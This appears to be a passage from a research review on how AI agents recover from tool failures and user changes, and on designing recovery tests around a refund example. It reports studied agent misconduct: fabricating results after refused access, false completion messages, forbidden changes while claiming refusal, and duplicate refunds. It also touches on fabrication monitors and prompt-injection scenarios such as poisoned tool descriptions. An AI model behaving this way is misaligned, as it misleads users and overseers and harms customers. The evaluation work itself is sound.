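Zhou and Chan (2026), in *ADEMA*, tested a complete system in which several models cooperate on long writing and coding tasks. They ran five versions of the system three times each on four scenarios, and 59 of the 60 runs produced valid results. The one invalid run came from the version without checkpoints, in the scenario designed to involve an interruption. In that scenario, two of the three runs without checkpoints were valid, compared with all three runs of the full system. Zhou and Chan treat this as their clearest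 evidence that checkpoints matter, but one failure placed at random among those six runs would fall in the group without checkpoints half the time.

Zhou and Chan also forced an interruption and resumed the task. The system's own evaluators scored the interrupted work 8.45, compared with 8.64 for uninterrupted work. Delivery completion was 89.0% with the interruption and 89.6% without it. They appear to describe only one run in each condition, so this shows that the system can resume a task but not how reliably.

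In the same study, AutoGen resumed none of three crashed runs, which seems to contradict its success in *The Hidden Footprint*. The setup probably explains the difference. Zhou and Chan's version of AutoGen saved no checkpoints, while the researchers in *The Hidden Footprint* saved its state and called its restore function themselves. If a developer leaves out either step, AutoGen restarts with none of its earlier state.

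*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes the smallest test, a planned pause. An agent cleaned up four records on a laptop, then a desktop computer took over and added them up correctly. This was one task with a safe stopping point, so it provides little evidence about crashes.

Even if the software preserves an agent's work, the model may not use it. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) studies agents that write code and lose their variables when a limit cuts them off. Keeping the variables eliminated errors about missing ones, which had occurred in 6.2 turns per run. But it closed only 17% of the quality gap between these agents and ones suited to the system, and the agents started over just as often. Telling them which variables had survived reduced the share of later turns in which they started over from 86% to 31%, but didn't improve the quality of the final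 work. Since the framework had kept the variables, the remaining problem lay with the model or its prompt, which was written for a system that erases them.

### When the user changes the request

When a user changes the request, the tools still work and only the goal is different. The agent has to replace the old goal everywhere, including in forms and pages it has already filled in.

*When Users Change Their Mind* tests how agents handle changes to a request partway through a task. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, adapts 165 web tasks in areas such as shopping, maps and software projects. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each request to leave out a detail, include a mistake or add an unnecessary condition. A later message from the user supplied the detail, corrected the mistake or withdrew the condition. The researchers ran the initial request without interruption, then replayed the run, inserted the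 user's message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue.

The published counts give these success rates:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |
| Average of all six without the update | 11% | 3% | 21% |

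The last row comes from agents that never received the update but still had to meet the final request. Comparing it with the other rows shows that agents used the new information, but not how much the interruption hurt them. Measuring the harm would require runs in which the agent gets the complete, correct request at the start. Without those runs, a score of 55% could reflect hard web tasks as much as trouble changing plans. All six models used the same framework and nothing crashed, so the differences in their scores come mainly from the models themselves.

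Most successful agents finished within about ten actions of the update. When the update was an addition, the average number of actions changed by no more than one for any model, while all six models generated more text, by 38 to 1,699 tokens per run. When an agent succeeded both with and without the update, the run with the update was slightly shorter on average. This suggests these agents built on their earlier work instead of starting over.

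In one map task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user specified a different starting point. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong route. The conversation no longer matched the environment, as happens with a badly aligned checkpoint.

In a separate test, users sent up to three messages. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek's rate stopped rising after the second message. Agents that received fewer messages were missing part of the request, so these results don't mean that interruptions help.

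The researchers also varied when they interrupted the task and concluded that larger models cope better with late interruptions and smaller models with early ones. The published data don't reliably support this conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have identical results on every website at three of the four interruption points. Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3 also have identical results at the latest point. Matches this exact are very unlikely to occur by chance and probably come from a copying error.

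## Trials of ways to improve recovery

One way to help an agent recover from a failed tool call is to send it a message about what to do next. The message can contain advice or facts the agent lacked, but it also gives another turn to an agent that was about to stop. Most trials don't separate these effects. The trial that best separates them found that advice can make recovery worse.

### Advice compared with a neutral reminder

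In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), Sachin Gupta (not the Gupta behind ReliabilityBench) ran agents on an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for storing code and tracking issues with it. The agents make real changes in GitLab, and only the failures are artificial. In each task, the agent must read some files, look through existing issues, create one new issue, write a report, check the result and finish with a short structured answer. The prompt supplies the exact text of the issue and the report, so the tasks test whether an agent can carry out a procedure.

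If an agent tried to finish with steps missing, the software could send it one message and let it continue. The neutral message only offered one more turn, in which the agent could keep or change its answer. The advice message listed the unfinished steps, named the checking tool, warned against repeating confirmed changes, and ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." Comparing the two isolates the effect of the advice fairly well, because both give the agent the same chance to continue. However, even the neutral message hints that steps are missing, since the software sends it only when they are.

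The 1,944 planned runs covered nine tasks, two agent frameworks, six conditions, three older OpenAI models and three kinds of message (the third was an earlier form of advice), with two runs of each combination. The conditions were:

- no failure
- a one-second rate limit
- a five-second rate limit
- a false confirmation that the agent had checked its work
- server errors that reject the first three changes
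- a loss of permission partway through, which makes the task impossible

| Model | Success with reminder | Success with advice | Difference in matched pairs | Range allowing for missing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 142/216 | 124/216 | −8.33 points | None missing |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 104/212 | 101/210 | 0.00 points | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67/200 | 73/198 | +1.06 points | −4.63 to +11.11 |

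In the 32 runs with the reminder and no failure, GPT-4.1 left GitLab in the correct state every time, but only 17 runs counted as successes. In the other 15, it skipped required reading and checking and didn't give a valid final answer. Since it often fell short even with no failure to recover from, its low scores don't mean that it recovers badly.

GPT-4o mini did better with the advice than without it in 2 of the matched pairs and worse in 20. In all 20 of the worse runs, the agent hit a rate limit, which lasted only one second in nine of them. The agent still had all six tools but made no more calls after the limit, and it reported that rate limiting had stopped it from finishing.

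The instruction to report blocked steps is an obvious possible cause, because an agent could apply it to a limit that was about to clear. In a small follow-up with 12 runs per version, GPT-4o mini succeeded 9 times with the original advice and 11 times without that instruction. It succeeded all 12 times when the advice also named the tools for the missing steps, and did the same with the neutral reminder.

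The result for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, suggests that the instruction to report blocked steps isn't the whole problem. In a separate set of 1,512 runs, the original advice won no pairs against the reminder and lost 17 (−7.91 points), all after the server errors. Sol succeeded in 17 of 36 such runs with the reminder and in none with the original advice. It also succeeded in none of 36 with the reworded advice, which left out the instruction. To get past these errors, an agent must keep trying through three rejections. One GPT-4.1 run in the main experiment did so by alternating between the issue and the report until both went through. A list of steps and prohibitions might discourage such persistence, but the data don't show why the Sol runs failed.

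The nine tasks come from only three kinds of incident, too few to conclude that advice generally does harm. A test that treats the tasks as independent gives p = 0.016 for GPT-4o mini, or 0.047 after correction for testing three models. A test that treats only the kinds of incident as independent gives p = 0.25, the lowest value it can produce with three groups.

An earlier experiment by Sachin Gupta also tested having the framework automatically retry the call once. After rate limits, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 21 of 48 runs with no late help, 46 with the retry, 46 with the reminder and 43 with advice. For a brief failure, then, an automatic retry can help as much as giving the model another turn. The retry barely helped after the false confirmation (3 of 24 runs, compared with 23 of 24 for the reminder) because there was no error to trigger it. GitLab was already in the correct state in all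 of those runs, so the improvement from the reminder was in checking and reporting.

### Giving the agent facts it lacks

Sachin Gupta then tested a revised policy. The framework first retries automatically after rate limits, server errors and failed checks. If the task is still unfinished, it sends the agent either a neutral reminder or a message that combines the framework's records with a suggested next step. For example, if GitLab created an issue but the agent received only an error, the second type of message includes the issue's number.

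On six tasks not used to develop this policy, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 135 of 192 planned runs with automatic recovery alone, 142 with the reminder and 161 with the records and advice. One outcome in the last group is unknown, so the gain over the reminder is between 9.90 and 10.42 percentage points. Losing permission made 24 runs in each group impossible to complete, so the agents with the records and advice finished nearly all of the other 168.

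More than half of the gain came from cases in which the request never reached GitLab. Agents recovered from these in 20 of 24 runs with the records and advice, but in only 9 of 24 with the reminder. Most of the remaining gain came from cases in which the confirmation was lost. The issue numbers seem to have mattered little, since agents succeeded in 47 of 48 runs without them and 46 of 48 with them. The gain may have come from the record of which operations had run, or from the suggested next step, such as listing the existing issues. Agents always received these two together, so the study can't show which one helped.

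GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 needed neither. On three earlier tasks with the same policy, both models finished every recoverable run with a known outcome using automatic recovery alone. These included all 12 of Sol's runs with server errors, which had caused its losses under the older policy. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a framework should handle this kind of persistence itself.

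The framework can pass on only information it has received. In these tests, GitLab's confirmation reached the framework before the software hid it from the agent. If the confirmation of the $83 refund never reaches the shop's framework, the framework has to query the payment service, as the agent would.

### Where the error appears

In the trials by Woo and colleagues, the guidance stayed the same but its place in the conversation changed. After a transient error, for example, the guidance was that repeating the same call should work. The trials covered 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows two models that responded very differently:

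| What the model receives | Qwen3-8B repeats the call after a transient error | Llama-3.1-8B stops after an unrecoverable error |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the tool's reply, no guidance | 0% | 2% |
| Error and guidance in the tool's reply | 8% | 10% |
| Error and guidance in the user's message, failed call removed | 100% | 0% |

Moving the text into the user's message fixed Qwen's problem but not Llama's. Llama stopped correctly in 59 of 60 cases when the failed call stayed in the conversation and a new user message after it contained the error and guidance. Moving only the error to the user's message, without guidance, reduced how often Qwen2.5-7B correctly stopped after unrecoverable errors from 100% to 30%.

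Woo and colleagues built the new-message arrangement into an inference engine, the program that runs a model and produces its replies. The engine has to recognise and classify each error from its text, without knowing what went wrong in the tool. They tested it on ToolMaze tasks that have no way around a broken tool:

| Models | Pass rate, transient errors | Pass rate, permanent errors |
|---|---|---|
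| Three with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 2.7% → 28.3% | 48.3% → 51.0% |
| Two with 32 and 70 billion parameters | 45.0% → 55.0% | 51.0% → 62.0% |

On explicit errors, the smaller models gained an average of 14.2 points and the larger ones 10.5. Passing a task with a permanent error means only that the agent stopped calling tools, so those gains don't mean that more users got what they asked for.

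The engine attached the correct guidance to 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance to 3.9%, and none to the rest. In another version, the software that ran the tools had access to the exact kind of failure and always added the right guidance. This version did 17 to 19 points better than the engine, even though it put the guidance in the tool's reply, which is generally the weaker position. Identifying the kind of failure therefore seems to matter more than where the guidance appears.

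On Kraishan's tasks, the engine made no measurable difference (−1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones). It probably had little room to help, because a single timeout hardly changed the final state in Kraishan's experiment. The engine also gives no guidance about missing tools, the most damaging failure in that experiment.

The engine improved honesty more in a small trial with a coding agent. When a data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the guidance and in 7 of 12 without it. In 5 of the runs without guidance, the agent wrote a results file that it must have made up.

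Two risks remain untested. The engine can't tell whether a call is safe to repeat, so its advice to retry could cause a second refund. Models may also give more weight to text in a user message than to text from a tool, and someone who controls a tool's error messages could exploit this to give the agent instructions.

### A second model that checks the work

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also tests a monitor, a second model that watches the agent and checks its answer. Kaynar and colleagues first tried simply asking a model whether the final answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. They then moved most of the checking into ordinary code:

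1. **During the run:** Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each step for problems such as repeated identical calls, and can send the agent a correction up to five times.
2. **Recalculation:** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code recomputes it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match.
3. **Source check:** Code extracts the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool result.
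4. **Restatement:** If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to state its result again.
5. **Change of question:** A model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

A rejected answer goes back to the agent, which can revise it once. In the shop example, a refund of $83 would pass recalculation because the order lists items at $48 and $35, and an invented $90 would fail. But if the order lookup returns only the $48 kettle and omits the $35 item, a refund of $48 passes every check done in code.

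| | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Instruction never to invent values | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% |
| Monitor without the last check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

The instruction achieved more than half of the full monitor's reduction in fabrication with almost no overhead, but only the monitor increased correct answers, mostly among the weaker agents. Correct answers rose from 19% to 39% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 33% to 55% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 68% to 74% for DeepSeek V4. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

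With partial data, the monitor reduced the fabrication rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of these 324 runs, because only an error triggers it and partial data doesn't produce one.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from checking. The monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, and it made 6.4 extra model calls per run on average. Its prompt listed the testbed's own failure types with the right response to each, such as retrying a locked database once or twice. Kaynar and colleagues didn't test a neutral reminder sent at the same moments, so extra turns may account for part of the gain in correct answers.

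### Letting the framework choose the remedy

A framework can match its response to the type of failure instead of always retrying. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) lists such responses. After a timeout, the framework waits and retries, then tries an equivalent tool. It repairs badly formed arguments, fetches outdated information again, and compares conflicting results with an independent source. Each response uses part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the framework stops or hands the problem to somebody else.

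Over 100 simulated tasks at six failure rates, this design succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for retries alone and 93.8% for making a new plan after each failure. A further test gave each method the same number of recovery attempts:

| Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched response | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| New plan | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
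| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

Matching the response to the failure helps most when there is only one attempt. With five, the advantage is under one point.

These numbers come from a program with no language model in it, and Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote both the failures and the responses to them. Each new attempt also appears to get a fresh random draw, as in the stress tests where failures clear on the next try. That would explain why plain retries succeeded in 73.1% of runs with outdated information, a problem that repeating a request wouldn't normally fix. When a live model ran 15 of the tasks, each of the three methods succeeded in all 30 of its runs. The design is sensible, but these results are weak evidence that it beats simple retries in practice.

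### Training on failures

Unlike the remedies above, *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself. It trained four open models on more than 50,000 records of tool use with added failures, for which GPT-5 wrote the recoveries. When the trained agent meets an error, it also looks up the most similar of at least 55 example failures and follows the recovery listed for it.

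The table shows the recovery rate, which is the share of failures from which the agent recovered. The column "Instructions 70% of the time" shows results for a comparison agent that could see recovery instructions with a probability of 0.7 and apparently did not have the special training.

| Model | Original model | Instructions 70% of the time | PALADIN without look-up | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
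| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

For all four models, frequent access to recovery instructions helped more than the training alone. Llama did no better after PALADIN's training without the look-up (48.6%) than after training only on successful runs (49.2%). Much of PALADIN's improvement therefore seems to come from the instructions it looks up.

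The test also favours PALADIN because GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used in training, simulated the tools and graded the results against expected recovery strategies. Vuddanti and colleagues report that the method works on failures absent from the look-up list, but their recovery rates for those failures match the main results to one decimal place for all four models. The researchers may have repeated the main results by mistake.

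Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, train a model on its own mistakes with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In the standard method, GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each request, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail equally, the model learns nothing from that request. Fission-GRPO takes a failed attempt, adds an error message and has the model try several more times from that point.

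On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 28.75% before training, 42.75% with GRPO and 46.75% with Fission-GRPO. With Fission-GRPO, the model's chance of succeeding after at least one error was 5.7 points higher than with GRPO. Fission-GRPO's extra attempts don't explain the gain, because GRPO reached only 41.75% with the same number of training updates. Another GRPO variant reached 44.88%, so Fission-GRPO's lead over the best alternative is less than two points.

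The content of the error message mattered here too. With the same generic message after every failure, accuracy was 44.00%, only 1.25 points above GRPO. The specific messages came from a model that had seen the correct call and been told not to reveal it. Human raters judged that 96 of 100 messages didn't give the answer away, but the standard may have been generous, since one example of an acceptable message, "parameter status expects value OPEN", contains the value the agent needs.

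Nearly all of these errors are the model's own wrong calls, so the result provides little evidence about outages. Zhang and colleagues trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may already have this skill.

### Information, extra turns and stronger models

| Remedy | What it adds | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry | Another try, without using the model | GPT-4o mini, after rate limits |
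| Neutral reminder | Another turn and a hint that something is missing | GPT-4o mini |
| Original advice in *AgentFaultBench* | The same turn, with a list of steps and rules | No clear gain; losses for GPT-4o mini and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Framework's records and a next step | Facts the agent didn't have | GPT-4o mini; Sol and Claude had no room to improve |
| Guidance in a new user message | The kind of failure, when the engine recognises it | Open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters |
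| Monitor | Extra turns, checks against tool results and a stronger model's judgement | Mostly the two Llama models |
| PALADIN | Practice, plus recovery instructions during the task | Four open models |
| Fission-GRPO | Practice at correcting wrong calls | Small Qwen models |

Remedies that add information have generally worked better than extra turns. In ToolBench-X, for example, specific hints raised accuracy far more than ten extra rounds did. An extra turn is still useful when a failure clears quickly, but the framework can often retry the call using fewer resources. Automatic retries suit only calls that are safe to repeat, because they made duplicate changes more common in Li's experiment.

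The best current models may need no help beyond a framework that retries when failures are obvious and fixable, but the evidence comes only from tests of Sol and Claude on three related GitLab tasks. None of the trials of message placement, monitoring or training used a frontier model as the agent, so the gains in those trials may not carry over to frontier models.

Information about silent failures can still help strong models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave far fewer wrong answers once Dip and colleagues' software warned it about a suspect count. The monitor, by contrast, usually did nothing about partial data because it acted only after an error. A remedy for silent failures has to check results that look normal, which requires extra queries on every task, even when nothing is wrong.

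## What a sound recovery test must control and measure

To compare how well two agents recover, or to test whether a remedy works, testers have to control the conditions each agent faces and decide beforehand what it should do. The $83 refund example is simple enough to show how.

### Eight versions of one refund

The shop's agent works in an isolated copy of the shop, where the payment service keeps full records but moves no real money. The agent can look up orders, refund a card, send a bank transfer, file a warehouse ticket and hand a case to staff. The shop's rules allow refunds by card or bank transfer. Every run starts with the same broken $48 kettle and $35 toaster.

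| Version | What fails, and for how long | Another route | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | Not needed | Refund $83 once, file the ticket, tell the customer |
| Brief outage | The first card refund gets a 503 error | Retry | Wait, retry, finish |
| Lasting outage | Every card refund gets a 503 error | Bank transfer | Transfer $83, finish |
| Dead end | Every card refund and transfer gets a 503 error | None | File the ticket, hand the refund to staff, tell the customer it is still outstanding |
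| Lost confirmation | The service pays, but the agent gets a timeout | Read the order | Find the refund, don't repeat it, finish |
| Lost request | The request never arrives, and the agent gets the same timeout | Read the order, then retry | Find no refund, send one, finish |
| Truncated order | The first order lookup omits the toaster | Look again | Notice that the customer named two items, refund $83 |
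| Killed session | The agent's program dies after the payment and before the ticket | Saved conversation and order record | Find the refund, file the ticket, finish |

The lost confirmation and the lost request should be tested as a pair because the agent sees the same text in both. An agent that never repeats a refund passes only the lost-confirmation case, while one that always repeats it passes only the lost-request case. To pass both, an agent has to check the order before deciding whether to repeat the refund. Pairing the brief outage with the dead end similarly catches agents that always give up or always persist.

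In this test, a lost request must never arrive later. Li proved that checking alone can't protect against a late request, so a test that allowed late requests would be fair only if the payment service accepted an idempotency key.

In the killed-session test, the interruption should be triggered by an event rather than a fixed time. The test software should kill the agent's program when the refund appears in the payment records, then restart it with the saved conversation. If it killed every program after 40 seconds, a fast agent might already have filed the ticket and a slow one might not yet have requested the refund. Testers should also add a matching case in which the software kills the program just before it sends the refund request. Otherwise, an agent could pass by always assuming that the refund went through.

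A test that includes a dead end needs a rule for when the agent should stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives such rules for twelve obstacles in coding tasks. For example, if the source folder is read-only, the agent has enough evidence once the system has denied its edit and it has seen why, either from the folder's ownership or from a refused permission change. Handing over before that point counts as premature, and continuing long after that point counts as over-persistence. Across eight models, the agent gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, but in 33.5% it carried on until it had used up its 80-step budget.

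For the refund, the rule could be three refused card refunds, with pauses between them, and one refused transfer. The number three is a judgement, so testers should set it before they see any results. They should also give every agent the same way to hand over a case. When Chen and colleagues added a handover tool and instructions for using it, the share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

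### Repeated clean runs

An agent may fail the refund task even when every tool works. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies across runs with the same setup. They ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, ten times with each of twelve combinations of model, framework and temperature setting, for 60,000 runs in all. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

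Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most probable next word, did not remove the variation between runs. Small numerical differences in how servers process requests can still change which word the model chooses. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text, and the differences then grew. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model searched a single file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, and only the second run fixed the bug.

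Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation they observed, detecting a 2-point difference between agents takes nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. A recovery test with few tasks averages over fewer results, so its score can vary more from run to run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense task and 0.10 on another, although the software started in the same state.

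The refund test therefore needs about as many clean runs as runs of each failure. If an agent succeeds in 90% of clean runs and 80% of runs with a brief outage, the outage lowers its success rate by about 10 percentage points. Testers should compare each run with the listed correct outcomes rather than with a single clean run, which is an unreliable reference. In Kraishan's experiment, two clean runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

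### The same failure and the same framework

Each agent should receive the same error text at the same point in the task. *When Tools Fail* does this by storing one fixed reply for each task and failure type, so no model gets a clearer error message than another.

The framework's retry policy also has to stay fixed, because automatic retries can hide the brief outage from the model. The simplest design is to compare models with automatic retries off, then test them with retries on as a separate condition. Refund retries should stay off unless the service uses an idempotency key to prevent duplicate refunds.

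A test must also control the agent's instructions. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt that required the model to state, before answering, whether it had retrieved the data. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Such a sentence can make grading easier, but it changes the behaviour under test, so it belongs in the prompt only if the deployed agent will have it too.

Unplanned failures will happen alongside the injected ones. The test machine may run out of memory, or the model service may return a real 503 that looks like an injected one. The tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks each injected failure on the record of the affected call, so unmarked errors are easy to find.

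When a run ends by accident, its outcome is unknown, and testers can report a range for the missing results, as Sachin Gupta did. They should still check the payment records, because an agent that paid twice before the crash has already caused harm. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), a study of damage to business databases, likewise counts a harmful change even if the run later ends in an error.

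### Counting only the runs that met the failure

Suppose testers run the lasting-outage test 100 times. In 30 runs, the agent sends a bank transfer without trying the card refund, so it never encounters the outage. In the other 70, it gets the error, and in 35 of those it still reaches a correct result.

| Treatment of the 30 unexposed runs | Calculation | "Recovery rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 35 ÷ 70 | 50% |
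| Counted as recoveries | (35 + 30) ÷ 100 | 65% |
| Counted as failures | 35 ÷ 100 | 35% |

Only the 50% figure measures recovery. Counting runs that never met the outage as recoveries can also give different scores to agents that recover equally well. If a second agent meets the outage in 90 of 100 runs and recovers in 45, its recovery rate is also 50%, but counting the other 10 runs as recoveries raises it to 55%. The first agent then seems 10 points better only because it used the card refund less often.

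For 35 recoveries in 70 exposed runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 38% to 62%. Counting the unexposed runs as recoveries would wrongly give a narrower interval, about 56% to 74%. Halving the width of the correct interval would take four times as many runs, or 400 in total. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recovery rates of 50% and 60%, testers need nearly 400 exposed runs per agent, or about 550 runs in total at this rate of exposure. These figures are for one refund task, so even a narrow interval wouldn't show how the agent handles other work.

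Exposure was this low in Kraishan's experiment, where agents met the missing tool in only 273 of the 384 runs meant to include one (71%). They recovered in 39.9% of those 273. Counting the other 111 runs as recoveries would have raised the rate to about 57% and removed most of the gap to the clean runs.

Leaving out unexposed runs can make comparisons between agents unfair, because only the runs in which the agent chose the card refund remain, and agents may differ in when they choose it. ToolMaze avoids the problem by breaking whichever of the equivalent tools the agent calls first. Where that isn't possible, testers should publish the success rate over all 100 runs next to the recovery rate.

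For silent failures, testers also need to know when the agent could have noticed the problem. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted silent failures in τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. In one, the airline's tool reports that it has changed a booking when it hasn't. An agent can discover this by reading the booking again, either before or after telling the customer. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it at some point. It saw the evidence before first using the affected information in 17 of these runs, and only afterwards in 27. The 17 runs are much better evidence than the other 27 that agents disregard what they have seen. In the truncated-order version of the refund, the customer's message names both items at the start, so the agent always has the evidence in time.

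### Scoring a run

A single pass mark would hide most of what the refund test can measure. The table scores some possible runs on five separate counts:

| Run | Outside state | Duplicated effects | Final message | Stopping | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost confirmation: reads the order, files the ticket | Correct | 0 | True | Correct | 1 call |
| Lost confirmation: refunds again, reports one refund | Wrong, $166 paid | 1 | False | Correct | 1 call and $83 |
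| Brief outage: hands over after one error, says so | Wrong, no refund | 0 | True | Too early | Staff time |
| Dead end: follows the stopping rule | Correct | 0 | True | Correct | 4 calls and staff time |
| Dead end: hands over, promises the money today | Correct | 0 | False | Correct | 4 calls and staff time |
| Dead end: retries until the run ends | Wrong, no handover | 0 | None | Too late | 40 calls |
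| Killed session: starts over, reports one refund | Wrong, $166 paid | 1 | False | Correct | 3 calls and $83 |

**Outside state and duplicates.** Scores for outside state and duplicates should come from the shop's own records, kept separate from what the agent reports, as in Xu's experiment. Khurdi found that one family of models made a forbidden change while saying it had refused. A grader who read only the conversation would have called those runs safe. Duplicates need a separate score because the final balance can hide them. If an agent pays a customer $83 twice and then takes one payment back, the final balance is correct, but the customer has still seen the extra money arrive and leave.

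A program can compare the amounts in the agent's final message with the payment records, but deciding whether "you should be all set" claims that a refund was made takes judgment. A few broad labels are safer than many narrow ones, because the model judges in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues agreed far more often on broad categories.

To measure the extra work and time recovery takes, including waiting time, testers should subtract an agent's average on clean runs from its total on disrupted runs, as Kraishan did with steps. Without the subtraction, an agent that always reads the order twice would seem to make the second call to recover.

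Now suppose that two agents each meet the lost confirmation 100 times:

| | Successes | Duplicate refunds | False messages | Stopped too early | Overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | $0 |
| Agent B | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 | $1,660 |

In each of its 20 failures, Agent A didn't check the order, but it told the customer the truth and asked staff to look. If a staff check costs $5, these failures cost the shop $100. Agent B paid 20 customers twice and reported one refund each time. A benchmark that published only success rates would rank the two agents equally.

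Testers need many runs to find rare harm. In Khurdi's study, which injected no failures, Claude Opus 4.6 made an unauthorised change in 5 of 32 runs of a task that required approval first. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and testers would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even if an agent makes no duplicate refunds in 70 exposed runs, its true rate of duplicate refunds could still be as high as 4%.

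The scoring program can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out that such errors are hard to notice because the scorer itself would have to detect them. One precaution is to run simple scripts in place of the agent. A script that does nothing, one that always retries and one that always hands over should each fail some of the eight versions. Kraishan also checked the injector before collecting data, confirming that clean runs contained no planned failure and that each planned failure occurred exactly once.

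### Recording a run and changing one reply

A tester can hold most of a run constant by recording it and playing it back with a single change. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, released a tool in July 2026 that does this for agents connected to MCP servers. It works in up to three runs:

1. The agent does the task with its real tools, and AgentCheck records every reply.
2. The agent starts the same task again and receives the recorded replies, except that AgentCheck replaces one of them with a failure. If the agent then makes a call that isn't in the record, the call goes to the real tool.
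3. The developer adds a possible fix, such as an automatic retry, and AgentCheck runs the agent again with the identical failure. It confirms the fix if the agent now passes every check it failed before.

AgentCheck comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 failure types. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on them, giving every agent the same fixed replies. Two of the five used Gemini 2.5 Flash in different frameworks and had identical totals in every group, so they share a column:

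| Failure types | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, server error, refused permission, renamed field | 39/40 | 40/40 | 39/40 | 26/40 |
| Outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data | 29/40 | 19/40 | 15/40 | 13/40 |
| Hidden instructions, poisoned tool description, false claim, request to leak data | 37/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 | 38/40 |
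| All | 105/120 | 96/120 | 89/120 | 77/120 |

Every agent did worst when a tool returned bad data without an error message, which matches the experiments on silent failures. In one scenario, a user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current.

These scores measure whether an agent handles a failure properly, which is not always the same as recovering from it. To pass a timeout scenario, an agent has to acknowledge the problem and not invent a result. An agent that reported the refund had timed out and then stopped would pass without finding out whether the customer had the money.

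Automatic retries raised Llama's score on timeout scenarios from three to ten out of ten, but its score on outdated data stayed at three or four. The model was the same, so an uncontrolled retry policy can greatly distort a comparison.

Mazumder and Lia reran 36 scenarios, got identical results, and concluded that any difference between two runs comes from the failure, not from noise. That conclusion seems too strong, because in their own later baseline run on the full set, Llama passed three of the ten scenarios with irrelevant data instead of one, and seven of the ten with requests to leak data instead of eight. With scores this variable, DeepSeek's nine-scenario lead over Gemini could be due to chance, though its 28-scenario lead over Llama is too large for that.

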